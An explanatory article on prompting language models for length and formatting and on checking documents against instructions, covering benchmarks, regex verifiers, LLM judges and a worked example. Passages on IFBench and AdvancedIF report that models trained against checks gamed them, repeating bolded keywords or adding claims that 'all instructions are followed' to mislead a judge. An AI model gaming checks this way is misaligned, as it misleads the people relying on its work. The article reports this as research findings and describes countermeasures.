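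The rule on lists changed too. The previous prompt warned against over-formatting, and the new one omits that warning. *What we can learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 system prompt* (dbreunig, 2026) explains that prompts have to change to suit each model's quirks. Anthropic's guide supports this. Earlier models overused bullet points and bold in chat, while Fable 5.1 uses bold, headings and lists less, so an old rule against formatting may now remove structure that the text needs. Anthropic recommends deleting such rules or replacing them with a description of when each format is appropriate.

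Default length also varies between models. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 fits the length of its answers to the complexity of the task instead of using a fixed verbosity, so saved prompts are worth retesting when the model changes.

### Describing the form you want

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling the model what to do instead of what not to do. Its example replaces a ban on markdown with a request for smoothly flowing paragraphs. Little evidence supports using only the positive version. A user on OpenAI's forum tried it with GPT-4o and saw no improvement. In Freeburg's test, the prompt asked for flowing prose and named the forbidden elements, and nearly all the formatting disappeared. Anthropic's longer sample prompt also does both, so it is probably safest to describe the form you want and then name the one or two things to avoid.

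The same guide recommends giving a reason for an instruction. For example, a model told that a speech program will read its answer aloud can infer other requirements besides avoiding ellipses. The guide also suggests writing the prompt in the style you want back, because removing markdown from the prompt can reduce it in the answer. Both suggestions are plausible, but Anthropic gives no figures for either.

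OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the result rather than long ones that prescribe a process. For a document, the result might be a two-page memo that lets a manager choose between two suppliers. The model can infer more about which sections to include from that description than from "be concise".

### Instructions compared with examples

Anthropic's advice on examples isn't entirely consistent. Its general guide calls them one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, but *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that examples restricted what Anthropic's newest models would try. That finding concerns how models use tools, so it may not apply to writing style.

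Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, compared instructions and examples directly, but for code rather than prose. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a Python program that checks data files and calculates statistics from them, and was then asked to improve the program's readability, maintainability and error handling. Only the system prompt varied, with 40 runs for each of four versions: an empty prompt, instructions to write the minimum code that works, short sample functions, and the instructions and samples together.

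| System prompt | Tokens in first version | Tokens added in revision | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 2,560 | 266 | 10% |
| Examples | 2,036 | 268 | 13% |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 175 | 16% |
| Both | 759 | 126 | 17% |

Combining instructions and examples produced the shortest programs in both turns. Most of the reduction came from the instructions, which shortened the first version by 56%, while examples alone shortened it by 20%.

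Bohr also concludes that instructions limit growth during revision and examples don't. This is true of the number of tokens added, but the shortest programs grew the most in proportion to their size. The number of tokens is the fairer measure if better error handling takes about the same amount of code in any version of the program. If the additions depend on how much code there is to improve, the percentage is fairer, and the instructions didn't restrain growth at all.

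Nearly all the programs (317 of 320) passed a functional test, but the test was lenient and mainly checked whether the program produced any output. The instructions did remove a lot of documentation. Almost every function had an explanatory note when the prompt was empty or contained only examples, compared with 38% with instructions and 28% with both instructions and examples. The model was partly following the prompt, which had asked it to leave out notes unless a function's purpose was unclear, but someone maintaining the program might still want them.

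The study tested one model, one task and one wording of each prompt. Combining instructions with examples is therefore a tested way to shorten code, but only a plausible way to shorten documents. For a report, the example could be a page of suitable density from an earlier report. The model may also copy incidental features of the sample, which is why Anthropic recommends using several varied examples.

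### Do length limits make answers less accurate?

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that a tight limit made large models more accurate on some questions, although a limit could also reduce accuracy by leaving no room for reasoning. Hakim first gave 31 models 1,485 benchmark questions on mathematics, science, common sense and reading comprehension. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the questions (7.7%).

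Three small and four large models then answered those 115 questions under three conditions. The first used the ordinary prompt. The second asked for a brief answer, such as a math solution in under 50 words, or a letter and one sentence for a multiple-choice question. The third allowed only the final answer.

With the brief prompt, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, and their median answer fell from 197 tokens to 78. The small models' accuracy fell slightly, from 84.4% to 81.3%. Hakim concludes that large models introduce mistakes by elaborating too much. Some working still helped, since the large models' accuracy was only 61.7% when they gave just the final answer.

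The choice of questions probably exaggerates the benefit. Hakim selected questions that large models tended to get wrong, so almost any change to the prompt could correct more answers than it could spoil. The reverse was true for the small models. Hakim treats the different effects on the two groups as evidence that wordiness caused the errors, but the selection alone could produce a difference in the same direction. The study didn't test the brief prompts on the other 1,370 questions, so it doesn't show whether a limit improves accuracy overall.

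For multiple-choice questions, the brief prompt also asked for a letter, while the ordinary one didn't. The grading program marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a choice, so some of the improvement may come from answers that were easier to grade. Hakim checked 200 random answers by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. But Hakim selected questions that large models seemed to fail, and unreadable answers would be concentrated among those.

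Reading comprehension is a useful comparison because its ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No". The gap between small and large models there barely changed, from 23.5 points to 24.3. The mathematics results are better evidence for Hakim's explanation, because the brief prompt didn't specify an answer format and the large models went from 13.1 points behind the small ones to 7.7 points ahead. However, only 13 of the questions were mathematics problems of this kind.

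These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that trivial bans on commas or bullet points can make answers much less comprehensive, because the two studies measured different things. A benchmark question has one correct answer, so leaving out an accurate side remark doesn't lower the score and can raise it. But when raters judge how fully an answer explains vaccines, every omitted point counts against it.

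Most documents are closer to the vaccine explanation, so a word limit is safer when the request also lists what the document must include. The model then has less freedom to save words by dropping something important. When certain wording or formatting was banned in tests on small models, responses kept more of their length if the model wrote freely first and applied the ban in a rewrite.

### Dividing a long document into steps

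Working in steps lets a user catch a problem before it affects the whole document. The table grades the evidence for five common methods.

| Method | Failure it addresses | Main cost | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agree on an outline first | Unrequested sections | An extra round of work, and a weak outline shapes everything after it | Plausible |
| Give each section a word budget | Wrong total length | Repetition between sections and padding in thin ones | Plausible |
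| Ask for cuts before rewording | Lost or altered facts when condensing | Abrupt joins between passages | Plausible |
| Request targeted edits | Unrequested changes | Missed consequences elsewhere in the text | Recommended by Anthropic |
| Keep instructions few and close to the task | Missed instructions | Anything left out falls back to the default style | "Few" tested, "close" recommended by Anthropic |

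To work from an outline, the user first asks for headings with one line on what each section will cover. They delete or merge entries, then ask for text under the remaining headings and no others. An unwanted section is easy to remove while it is only one line long. Strong models followed section-by-section instructions well in the tests by Goldstein and colleagues, so they should be able to keep to an agreed outline, but those tests didn't compare the same documents written with and without one. A user who wants continuous prose should also say that the outline is only for planning, or the headings may appear in the text.

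Word budgets rely on models being more accurate over short lengths. The length deviation of the whole document, D, is the average of the sections' deviations, weighted by their budgets:

D = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is a section's budget and d is its deviation, so a consistent error carries through to the total.

LIFEBench's results for older models suggest how much writing a document in separate sections could help. When asked for 2,048 words at once, GPT-4o wrote about 1,100. If it were asked for eight separate sections of 256 words and made its usual error for that length, the document would have about 2,290 words. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same calculation gives about 2,130 words instead of 2,800. This assumes that a model treats each section like a separate short text, and nobody seems to have tested it on real documents.

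Sections written in separate requests may repeat the same background, and each may get its own introduction and conclusion. Including the earlier sections in the prompt should reduce repetition, but long inputs made most LIFEBench models less accurate at following length instructions. Putting all eight budgets in one request keeps the document together but gives the model eight more instructions to follow. Each budget should reflect how much its section has to cover, because a model may pad a thin section to reach the requested length.

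To shorten a draft, the user can first ask the AI which sentences or paragraphs could be cut, without changing the rest. After approving the list and deleting those passages, the user asks for rewording only where the remaining text no longer flows. The other sentences stay as they were, so there is much less to check for altered facts. This works poorly when every sentence is slightly wordy, because few whole sentences can be cut. A deletion can also leave a "this" or "however" that no longer refers to anything.

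Fable 5.1 is more likely than Fable 5 to rewrite a whole text file for a small change, so Anthropic's guide includes an instruction to save tokens by editing only the relevant part when the result would be the same. Anthropic says this brings Fable 5.1 into line with Fable 5 on small and medium changes. Its main concern is time and cost, since it finds that the resulting files are usually the same either way. But an edit that usually gives the same result may not be good enough for a contract or a long report, given the damage that repeated edits did in DELEGATE-52.

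In a chat window without editing tools, the user can ask the model to show each changed sentence next to the original, then paste the ones they accept into the document. They also need to check for other passages the changes have made out of date, such as a summary that still gives the old figure. Telling the model what to leave alone can also help. Anthropic reports that instructing Fable 5.1 not to add unrequested extras greatly reduced them in its programming work, with no measurable change in its success rate.

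The main evidence for giving few instructions comes from the stacking experiments, in which models missed more instructions as the list grew. Anthropic has also removed over 80% of the system prompt in Claude Code, its programming tool, for its newest models, with no measurable loss on its coding tests. This suggests the deleted text was unnecessary for those tests, but doesn't show that deleting it improved the results. Some of the requests Anthropic examined contained contradictory instructions, such as to document the code as appropriate and to add no comments. The new prompt replaces detailed rules about comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code. A writer could similarly ask for a new chapter to match the existing ones instead of giving several rules about headings, tone and paragraph length.

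The advice to keep instructions close to the task is less certain. Anthropic recommends putting instructions after long source documents and suggests the end-of-prompt reminder for Opus 5, but it wrote in its July 2026 article that newer models no longer need instructions repeated. Position made almost no difference in tests by Vasileva or Xu and colleagues, although neither compared putting instructions before and after a long document. Moving the instructions below the document takes only a few seconds, so it is worth doing even on weak evidence.

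## Checking a document against its instructions

A careful request makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out. Reading the result through will catch an obvious list, but 150 extra words are hard to notice, and a missing figure leaves no trace on the page. It is more reliable to check each instruction separately:

1. Split the request into single instructions that a text either meets or doesn't.
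2. Sort them into those a program can check, those that need a judge, and those that need a comparison with the source.
3. Run every check and write down the results.
4. Repair only the passages that failed.
5. Run every check again, including the ones that passed, because a repair can break something else.
6. Stop when everything passes or after three repairs, and fix whatever is left by hand.

Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure on documents. Researchers have tested many of its steps, though often on code or short benchmark answers.

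### Splitting and sorting the request

For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts turned requests into lists of yes-or-no questions. The questions for a guide to hikes in the Ozarks include whether it recommends five to eight hikes, orders them from shortest to longest, and puts each trail's name in bold, italics and underline. One answer only bolded the names, an error that someone judging the guide as a whole could easily have missed.

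A language model can draft the list, but it may leave something out. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with an expert's list, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.64, and 0.79 after training on thousands of expert lists.

Each check should correspond to words in the request. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a study of code grading, traced every check to a sentence in the task description so that code wouldn't fail for breaking an unstated rule. For example, if a request bans lists but doesn't mention bold, a check for bold would enforce a rule that isn't in the request.

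The instructions must also be compatible with each other. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, found a benchmark prompt that required exact repetition of a sentence containing commas but also banned commas, so no revision of the response could satisfy both instructions.

| Kind of check | Suitable for | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
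| Program | Things it can count or find | At most 400 words, no bullet points |
| Judge (a person or a model) | Tone, topic, suitability for a reader | Polite but firm |
| Comparison with the source | Things that must stay the same | Keep every figure |

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) also separates logical constraints, such as word counts and keywords, from semantic ones. It tests only two semantic constraints, tone and topic, because people disagree too much about qualities such as clarity. Anyone who asks for a clear document will therefore have to judge its clarity themselves.

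Training results support checking documents with both programs and LLM judges. In *VerIF* (2025), a model trained with both kinds of check scored 84.5 on a benchmark of program-checkable instructions. Removing the judge lowered the score to 74.7, and removing the programs lowered it to 76.2. On a benchmark with a wider range of instructions, removing the judge lowered the score by 13 points, while removing the programs did not lower it.

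### Patterns for words, headings, lists and bold

A verifier for visible structure usually searches the text line by line for markdown marks. It describes them with regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. These simple patterns are a reasonable starting point:

| Element | Pattern | What it finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word | `\S+` | Any run of characters without a space |
| Heading | `^#{1,6}\s+\S` | One to six hash signs at the start of a line, then a space and some text |
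| Bullet point | `^\s*[-*+]\s+\S` | A hyphen, asterisk or plus sign at the start of a line, then a space and some text |
| Numbered item | `^\s*\d+[.)]\s+\S` | A number at the start of a line, then a period or bracket |
| Bold | `\*\*[^*\n]+\*\*` | Text between pairs of asterisks |
| Bold line | `^\s*\*\*[^*\n]+\*\*:?\s*$` | A line that contains only bold text |

The word count is the least straightforward of these because "word" has several reasonable definitions. For example, "The well-known firm's Q3 revenue—£4.2 million—rose 6%" has 7 words if the program splits only at spaces, 9 if it also splits at em dashes, and 12 if it splits at every punctuation mark. Most sentences vary much less, but the choice of definition can matter in a report with many figures and a tight word limit.

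Markdown can inflate the word count. A program that splits text at spaces counts the hash sign of a heading and the hyphen of a bullet point as words. It counts a table row with three one-word cells as seven words, because it includes the four vertical bars. The program should remove these marks before counting. The user also has to decide, preferably before seeing the draft, whether headings, tables, captions and footnotes count towards the limit.

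A model asked for three sections may write three with real headings and a fourth under a bold line such as "Key takeaways". The heading pattern misses that line, so the section count also needs a pattern for lines that are entirely bold. A bold phrase at the start of a paragraph doesn't count as a heading, because the text continues on the same line.

The patterns also produce false alarms. A comment in program code often starts with a hash sign, which looks like a heading, and a line that begins with "2024." looks like a numbered item. If someone pastes the answer from a chat window into a word processor, the marks usually turn into real formatting and the patterns no longer match. The check then has to run on the original text or use the document's paragraph styles.

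An unrequested heading can make other checks fail. *CAPITU* (Bonás, Malaquias Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions in Brazilian Portuguese, including some to begin with a particular word. On 13 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 put a markdown heading first, so the checking program found a hash sign instead of the required word. In one case the heading itself began with that word. Whether that answer follows the instruction depends on whether a title counts as part of the text, which the instruction left unclear.

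### Strict and lenient scoring

This kind of checking became standard with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). The types include word counts, an exact number of bullet points, required keywords and a ban on commas. Short programs check all of them, so the results don't depend on a judge's opinion.

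Zhou and colleagues noticed that exact checks could fail answers that a person would accept. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a plain text search doesn't find it. They therefore reported two scores. The strict score checks the answer as it is. The lenient one (they call it loose) makes three possible changes:

- remove the asterisks that mark bold and italics
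- remove the first line, which may be a remark such as "Sure, here it is:"
- remove the last line, which may be a remark such as "Hope it helps."

Each of the three changes can be applied or skipped, which gives eight versions of the answer. On the lenient score, an instruction counts as followed if any version passes. GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the lenient one.

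Zhou and colleagues warn that lenient scoring can pass a text with the wrong length. If the limit is 100 words and a summary has 110, with 15 in the first line, dropping that line leaves 95 words and the summary passes, even if the line was part of it. For a real document, it is safer to delete any chat remarks by hand and then apply the strict check to what remains.

### Checking the checks

Verifiers are programs written by people, or increasingly by models, and they contain mistakes. Dong and colleagues found several in IFEval. One prompt asked for at least four hash signs, but its verifier could count only letters. Another asked for the letter "o" at least six times, but its verifier was set to require fewer than six.

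In the stacking benchmark by Anand and Chattaraj, a pilot audit reversed 8.0% of the verifier programs' verdicts. The researchers then made the programs strict about what an instruction means and lenient about cosmetic markup. For example, the programs ignore capitalization in required headings and accept any list marker as a bullet point.

Anand and Chattaraj later compared 19 of their 22 verifiers with about 500 human labels. Eighteen matched every label, though one did so only after they fixed it to stop mistaking the opening mark of a code block for a short title. The other verifier, which looks for at least two named sources, wrongly failed 3 answers out of 15. Some of the perfect results come from as few as 15 labels, and a verifier that was wrong 10% of the time would still match all 15 about one time in five.

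Bonás and colleagues had a person review 100 verdicts from CAPITU's programs. All 53 passes were correct, but 8 of the 47 failures were wrong. Five of those eight came from the bullet-list check, which required a minimum number of items that the prompt never mentioned. Comparing each check with the request would have caught that extra requirement.

False failures are more common than false passes in other fields too. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of programs that grade answers during training, reports that in mathematics at least 99% of the answers they accept are right. But they also reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, often because of notation or formatting. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports 28 defects in its own verifiers. Of these defects, 24 caused correct work to fail, and the benchmark's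 developers had first blamed the model for all but one of the 28.

When a check fails, the user should look at the passage before asking for a repair. A false failure leads to an unnecessary edit, and every edit can damage something else. False failures also become more common as checks are added. If ten independent checks each wrongly fail 2% of correct documents, about 18% of correct documents will fail at least one.

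Planting errors is a good way to test a set of checks. The code-grading study tested its checks on 16 deliberately broken programs, and they caught 15. The missed program sorted a list it should have left alone, but the test list was already in order, so sorting didn't change it. For a document, the user could add a bold line, a bullet point and 200 words to a correct text, delete one figure, and confirm that each check catches the error it is meant to catch and passes the original.

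This matters even more when a model writes the checks. *TellOnce* (2026) gave a system 31 rules for coding agents to turn into programs. The system correctly declined all 19 rules that no program could reliably judge. Only 8 of the other 12 became checks that passed all their test cases.

### What IFBench and AdvancedIF changed

By late 2025, GPT-5 followed the instructions in 95.9% of IFEval's prompts, so the benchmark was no longer useful for comparing the best models. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argue that most models had overfitted to its 25 types of instruction. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. Some of the difference from IFEval scores may come from harder instructions rather than overfitting,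 since many of the new ones are stranger than anything in IFEval.

IFBench also includes requests to rewrite an existing answer to meet a new instruction, which is closer to editing a document than writing a fresh answer is. Rewriting wasn't consistently easier. After training on single requests, one version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.7% on rewrites and 45.9% on fresh answers, while another scored 50.0% on rewrites and 55.8% on fresh answers.

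Pyatkin and colleagues also show that a text can pass every check without doing the task. They trained a model with verifiers, which are programs that check whether a text follows its instructions, and gave it a math problem about a flower shop with instructions to write at least 972 words, use certain keywords and highlight at least six passages. The model wrote the keywords in bold over and over.

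The same training raised a Tülu 3 model's IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2 but lowered its score for general answer quality from 33.5 to 21.3. When a reward model that scored the answer itself was added, the quality score was 31.6 and the IFEval score was 86.1. A checklist for a document likewise needs at least one question about whether the text achieves its purpose.

AdvancedIF covers instructions that programs can't easily check. Experts wrote its 1,645 conversations and up to 20 grading questions for each, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. Many conversations have several turns or include a system prompt. GPT-5 scored highest, averaging 78%. The experts kept only prompts that had made a model fail, so models should do better on ordinary requests.

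In AdvancedIF, an LLM, OpenAI's o3-mini, judges whether each answer meets each criterion. Its agreement with human experts was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so AdvancedIF's grading is less precise than IFEval's, though its tasks are more realistic. Llama 4 Maverick, without training as a judge, scored only 0.52.

### Scores for single instructions and for all of them

A high follow rate for single instructions can hide a low all-pass rate for whole documents. If a model's misses are independent, its all-pass rate for n instructions is its follow rate to the power n, which gives these figures:

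| Follow rate | 5 instructions | 10 instructions | 20 instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

For 95% of documents to meet all ten instructions, the follow rate has to be about 99.5%.

The difference between how often a model follows a single instruction and how often it follows all of them is small when a prompt has few instructions. On IFEval, where prompts usually have one to three, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of single instructions and all of them in 76.9% of prompts. The difference is larger on AdvancedIF, where conversations with a system prompt have about ten criteria each. GPT-5 met all the criteria in 73% of these conversations. If it met them equally often and independently, it would have met each one about 97% of the time.

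Misses aren't always independent. Dong and colleagues wrote ten variants of every IFEval prompt and counted a success only if a model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to about 78%. If each variant had failed independently at the original rate, the score would have fallen to about 66%, so the failures were probably concentrated in certain prompts. The multiplication is a useful estimate, but a user whose requests are all alike may do much better or much worse than the estimate.

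### What an LLM judge misses

A model can quickly check a document against its instructions, but its answer is unreliable for length and format. *The Metanym Game* (2026) had five models comment on the same short text. Gemini 3.1 Pro put it at 79 words and called it shorter than the reference texts, while Claude Opus 4.5 put it at about 120 and called it comparable. A program would have given the exact word count.

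Most of the judges that Soumik tested also favored markdown, so a judge may reward headings that the user ruled out. Self-praise in a document can also mislead a judge. When He and colleagues trained models using a judge's scores, the models added lines such as "all instructions are followed" to their answers. The researchers stopped this by adding a question about whether the answer was free of such remarks.

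Lost content is even harder for a judge to find. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and an edited copy and asked what was missing. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models that found 86% to 99.5% of insertions scored on average 56.9% lower on deletions. The suggested reason is that attention works by looking up tokens, and a gap has no token to look up. Those models are now old, but the test was fairly easy, since it used simple deletions and told the models to look for them.

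The 2026 study tested judges on medical notes. In its main example, a judge that read the whole note passed it even after the researchers had removed every mention of an important examination finding. A second method, which listed the facts first and checked each one separately, identified the missing finding. A physician who didn't know which version was which agreed that it was missing.

Judges can also miss a change in meaning. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) made small edits to texts and measured how seven judges responded. The judges were very stable when only the style changed (0.945) but reacted weakly when the meaning changed (0.319). They often detected when a claim had become broader but mostly missed when one had become more certain. Missing added certainty is a particular risk when condensing a text, because "may" and "in most cases" are easy to cut.

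Listing the facts in the source and looking for each one in the new version is a better check than a general similarity score. In DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues found that general similarity measures, including a GPT-5.4 judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in their detailed content scores.

### Repairing and stopping

A repair request should quote the faulty passage, state the instruction it breaks and say what has to change. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of models editing code for diagrams, found that even correct feedback often led to no progress or to new errors when it was vague or incomplete.

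The first round of checks may not reveal every problem. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) let models repair computer configuration files up to three times. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 70.4% to 84.4%, but failures at the last check rose from 9 to 14 because files that had failed an earlier check were now reaching the last one. Running all the checks in every round reveals such problems sooner.

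The limit of three repairs is based on judgement rather than measurement. It makes sense to stop sooner if the same check fails twice in a row or a new draft repeats an old one. The remaining problem is usually quicker to fix by hand, or it may be a conflict between two instructions that the user has to resolve.

The loop can also stop too early. In the diagram study, false passes were the most harmful mistakes because they ended the loop with errors still in place. A word counter's pass is enough to end the loop, but a person should confirm an LLM judge's pass before the document goes out.

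### A worked example: 6,000 words to 1,500

In this invented example, a county officer asks a model to cut a 6,000-word report on the local bus service to 1,500 words, give or take 5%, in three sections of continuous prose, keeping every figure.

The length has to be between 1,425 and 1,575 words. The officer decides that headings count and that a hyphenated word is one word. "Figures" means numbers, including dates, and the officer lists all 42 and what each one refers to. That is about one figure for every 36 words of the new version, which is tight but possible. With 400 figures, it would be one for every four words, and the request would need to change.

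Cutting each section to a quarter would give budgets of 600, 525 and 375 words. The costs section has a lot of figures for its length, so the officer moves 35 words to it from the section on plans. The table shows these budgets and how the sections turned out.

| Section | Source | Figures | Budget | First draft | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passengers | 2,400 | 18 | 600 | 640 | 605 |
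| Costs | 2,100 | 17 | 560 | 590 | 564 |
| Plans | 1,500 | 7 | 340 | 360 | 372 |
| "Key takeaways" | – | – | – | 110 | – |
| Total | 6,000 | 42 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 1,541 |

The first draft reads well but fails six of the eight checks.

| Check | First draft | After repair 1 | After repair 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,425 to 1,575 words | 1,700, fail | 1,529, pass | 1,541, pass |
| Three headings | 3, pass | 3, pass | 3, pass |
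| No bold lines used as headings | 1, fail | 0, pass | 0, pass |
| No list items | 4, fail | 0, pass | 0, pass |
| All 42 figures present | 40, fail | 41, fail | 42, pass |
| Figures refer to the same things | 1 wrong, fail | 0 wrong, pass | 0 wrong, pass |
| Claims no stronger than in the source | 1 stronger, fail | 0 stronger, pass | 0 stronger, pass |
| Sections read as connected prose | Pass | Pass | Pass |

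Programs run the first five checks. The search for figures has to match complete numbers, or it will find "27" inside "2027". It reports two figures missing, because the draft leaves out the 312 complaints and rounds the £1.86 million subsidy to "nearly £1.9 million".

The officer does the next two checks by comparing the draft with the source. The source gives a 6.4% rise in weekday trips, but the draft calls it a rise in all trips. The number search couldn't detect this error because the figure is unchanged. The draft also says a depot "will" open in 2028, while the source says it "could". For the last check, an LLM judge gives an opinion and the officer confirms it.

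The officer first deletes the "Key takeaways" line and the four bullet points under it, removing 110 words. The officer then gives the model specific corrections, such as "The costs section gives the subsidy as 'nearly £1.9 million'. The report says £1.86 million. Correct the figure and change nothing else." Restoring the complaints adds nine words, restoring "weekday" adds one, and correcting the subsidy removes one. The text is now 1,599 words, still 24 over the limit.

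The officer asks which sentences contain none of the listed figures and could be cut, then approves cutting 45 words from the passengers section and 25 from the costs section. This brings the total to 1,529 words.

Running every check again turns up a new problem. The report mentions an order for 27 electric buses, but the first draft gave that figure only in its bullet points, so deleting them removed it. Rechecking only the earlier failures would have confirmed the subsidy and the complaints but missed the omission of the buses.

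The second repair adds one sentence to the plans section, "The county plans to order 27 electric buses, all for urban routes." Its 12 words bring the total to 1,541, or 2.7% over the target. The plans section is now 32 words over its budget, which is fine because the budgets were a planning aid and the request set only a total length. The officer runs all eight checks a third time, including the comparison of all 42 figures with the source, and stops when they pass.
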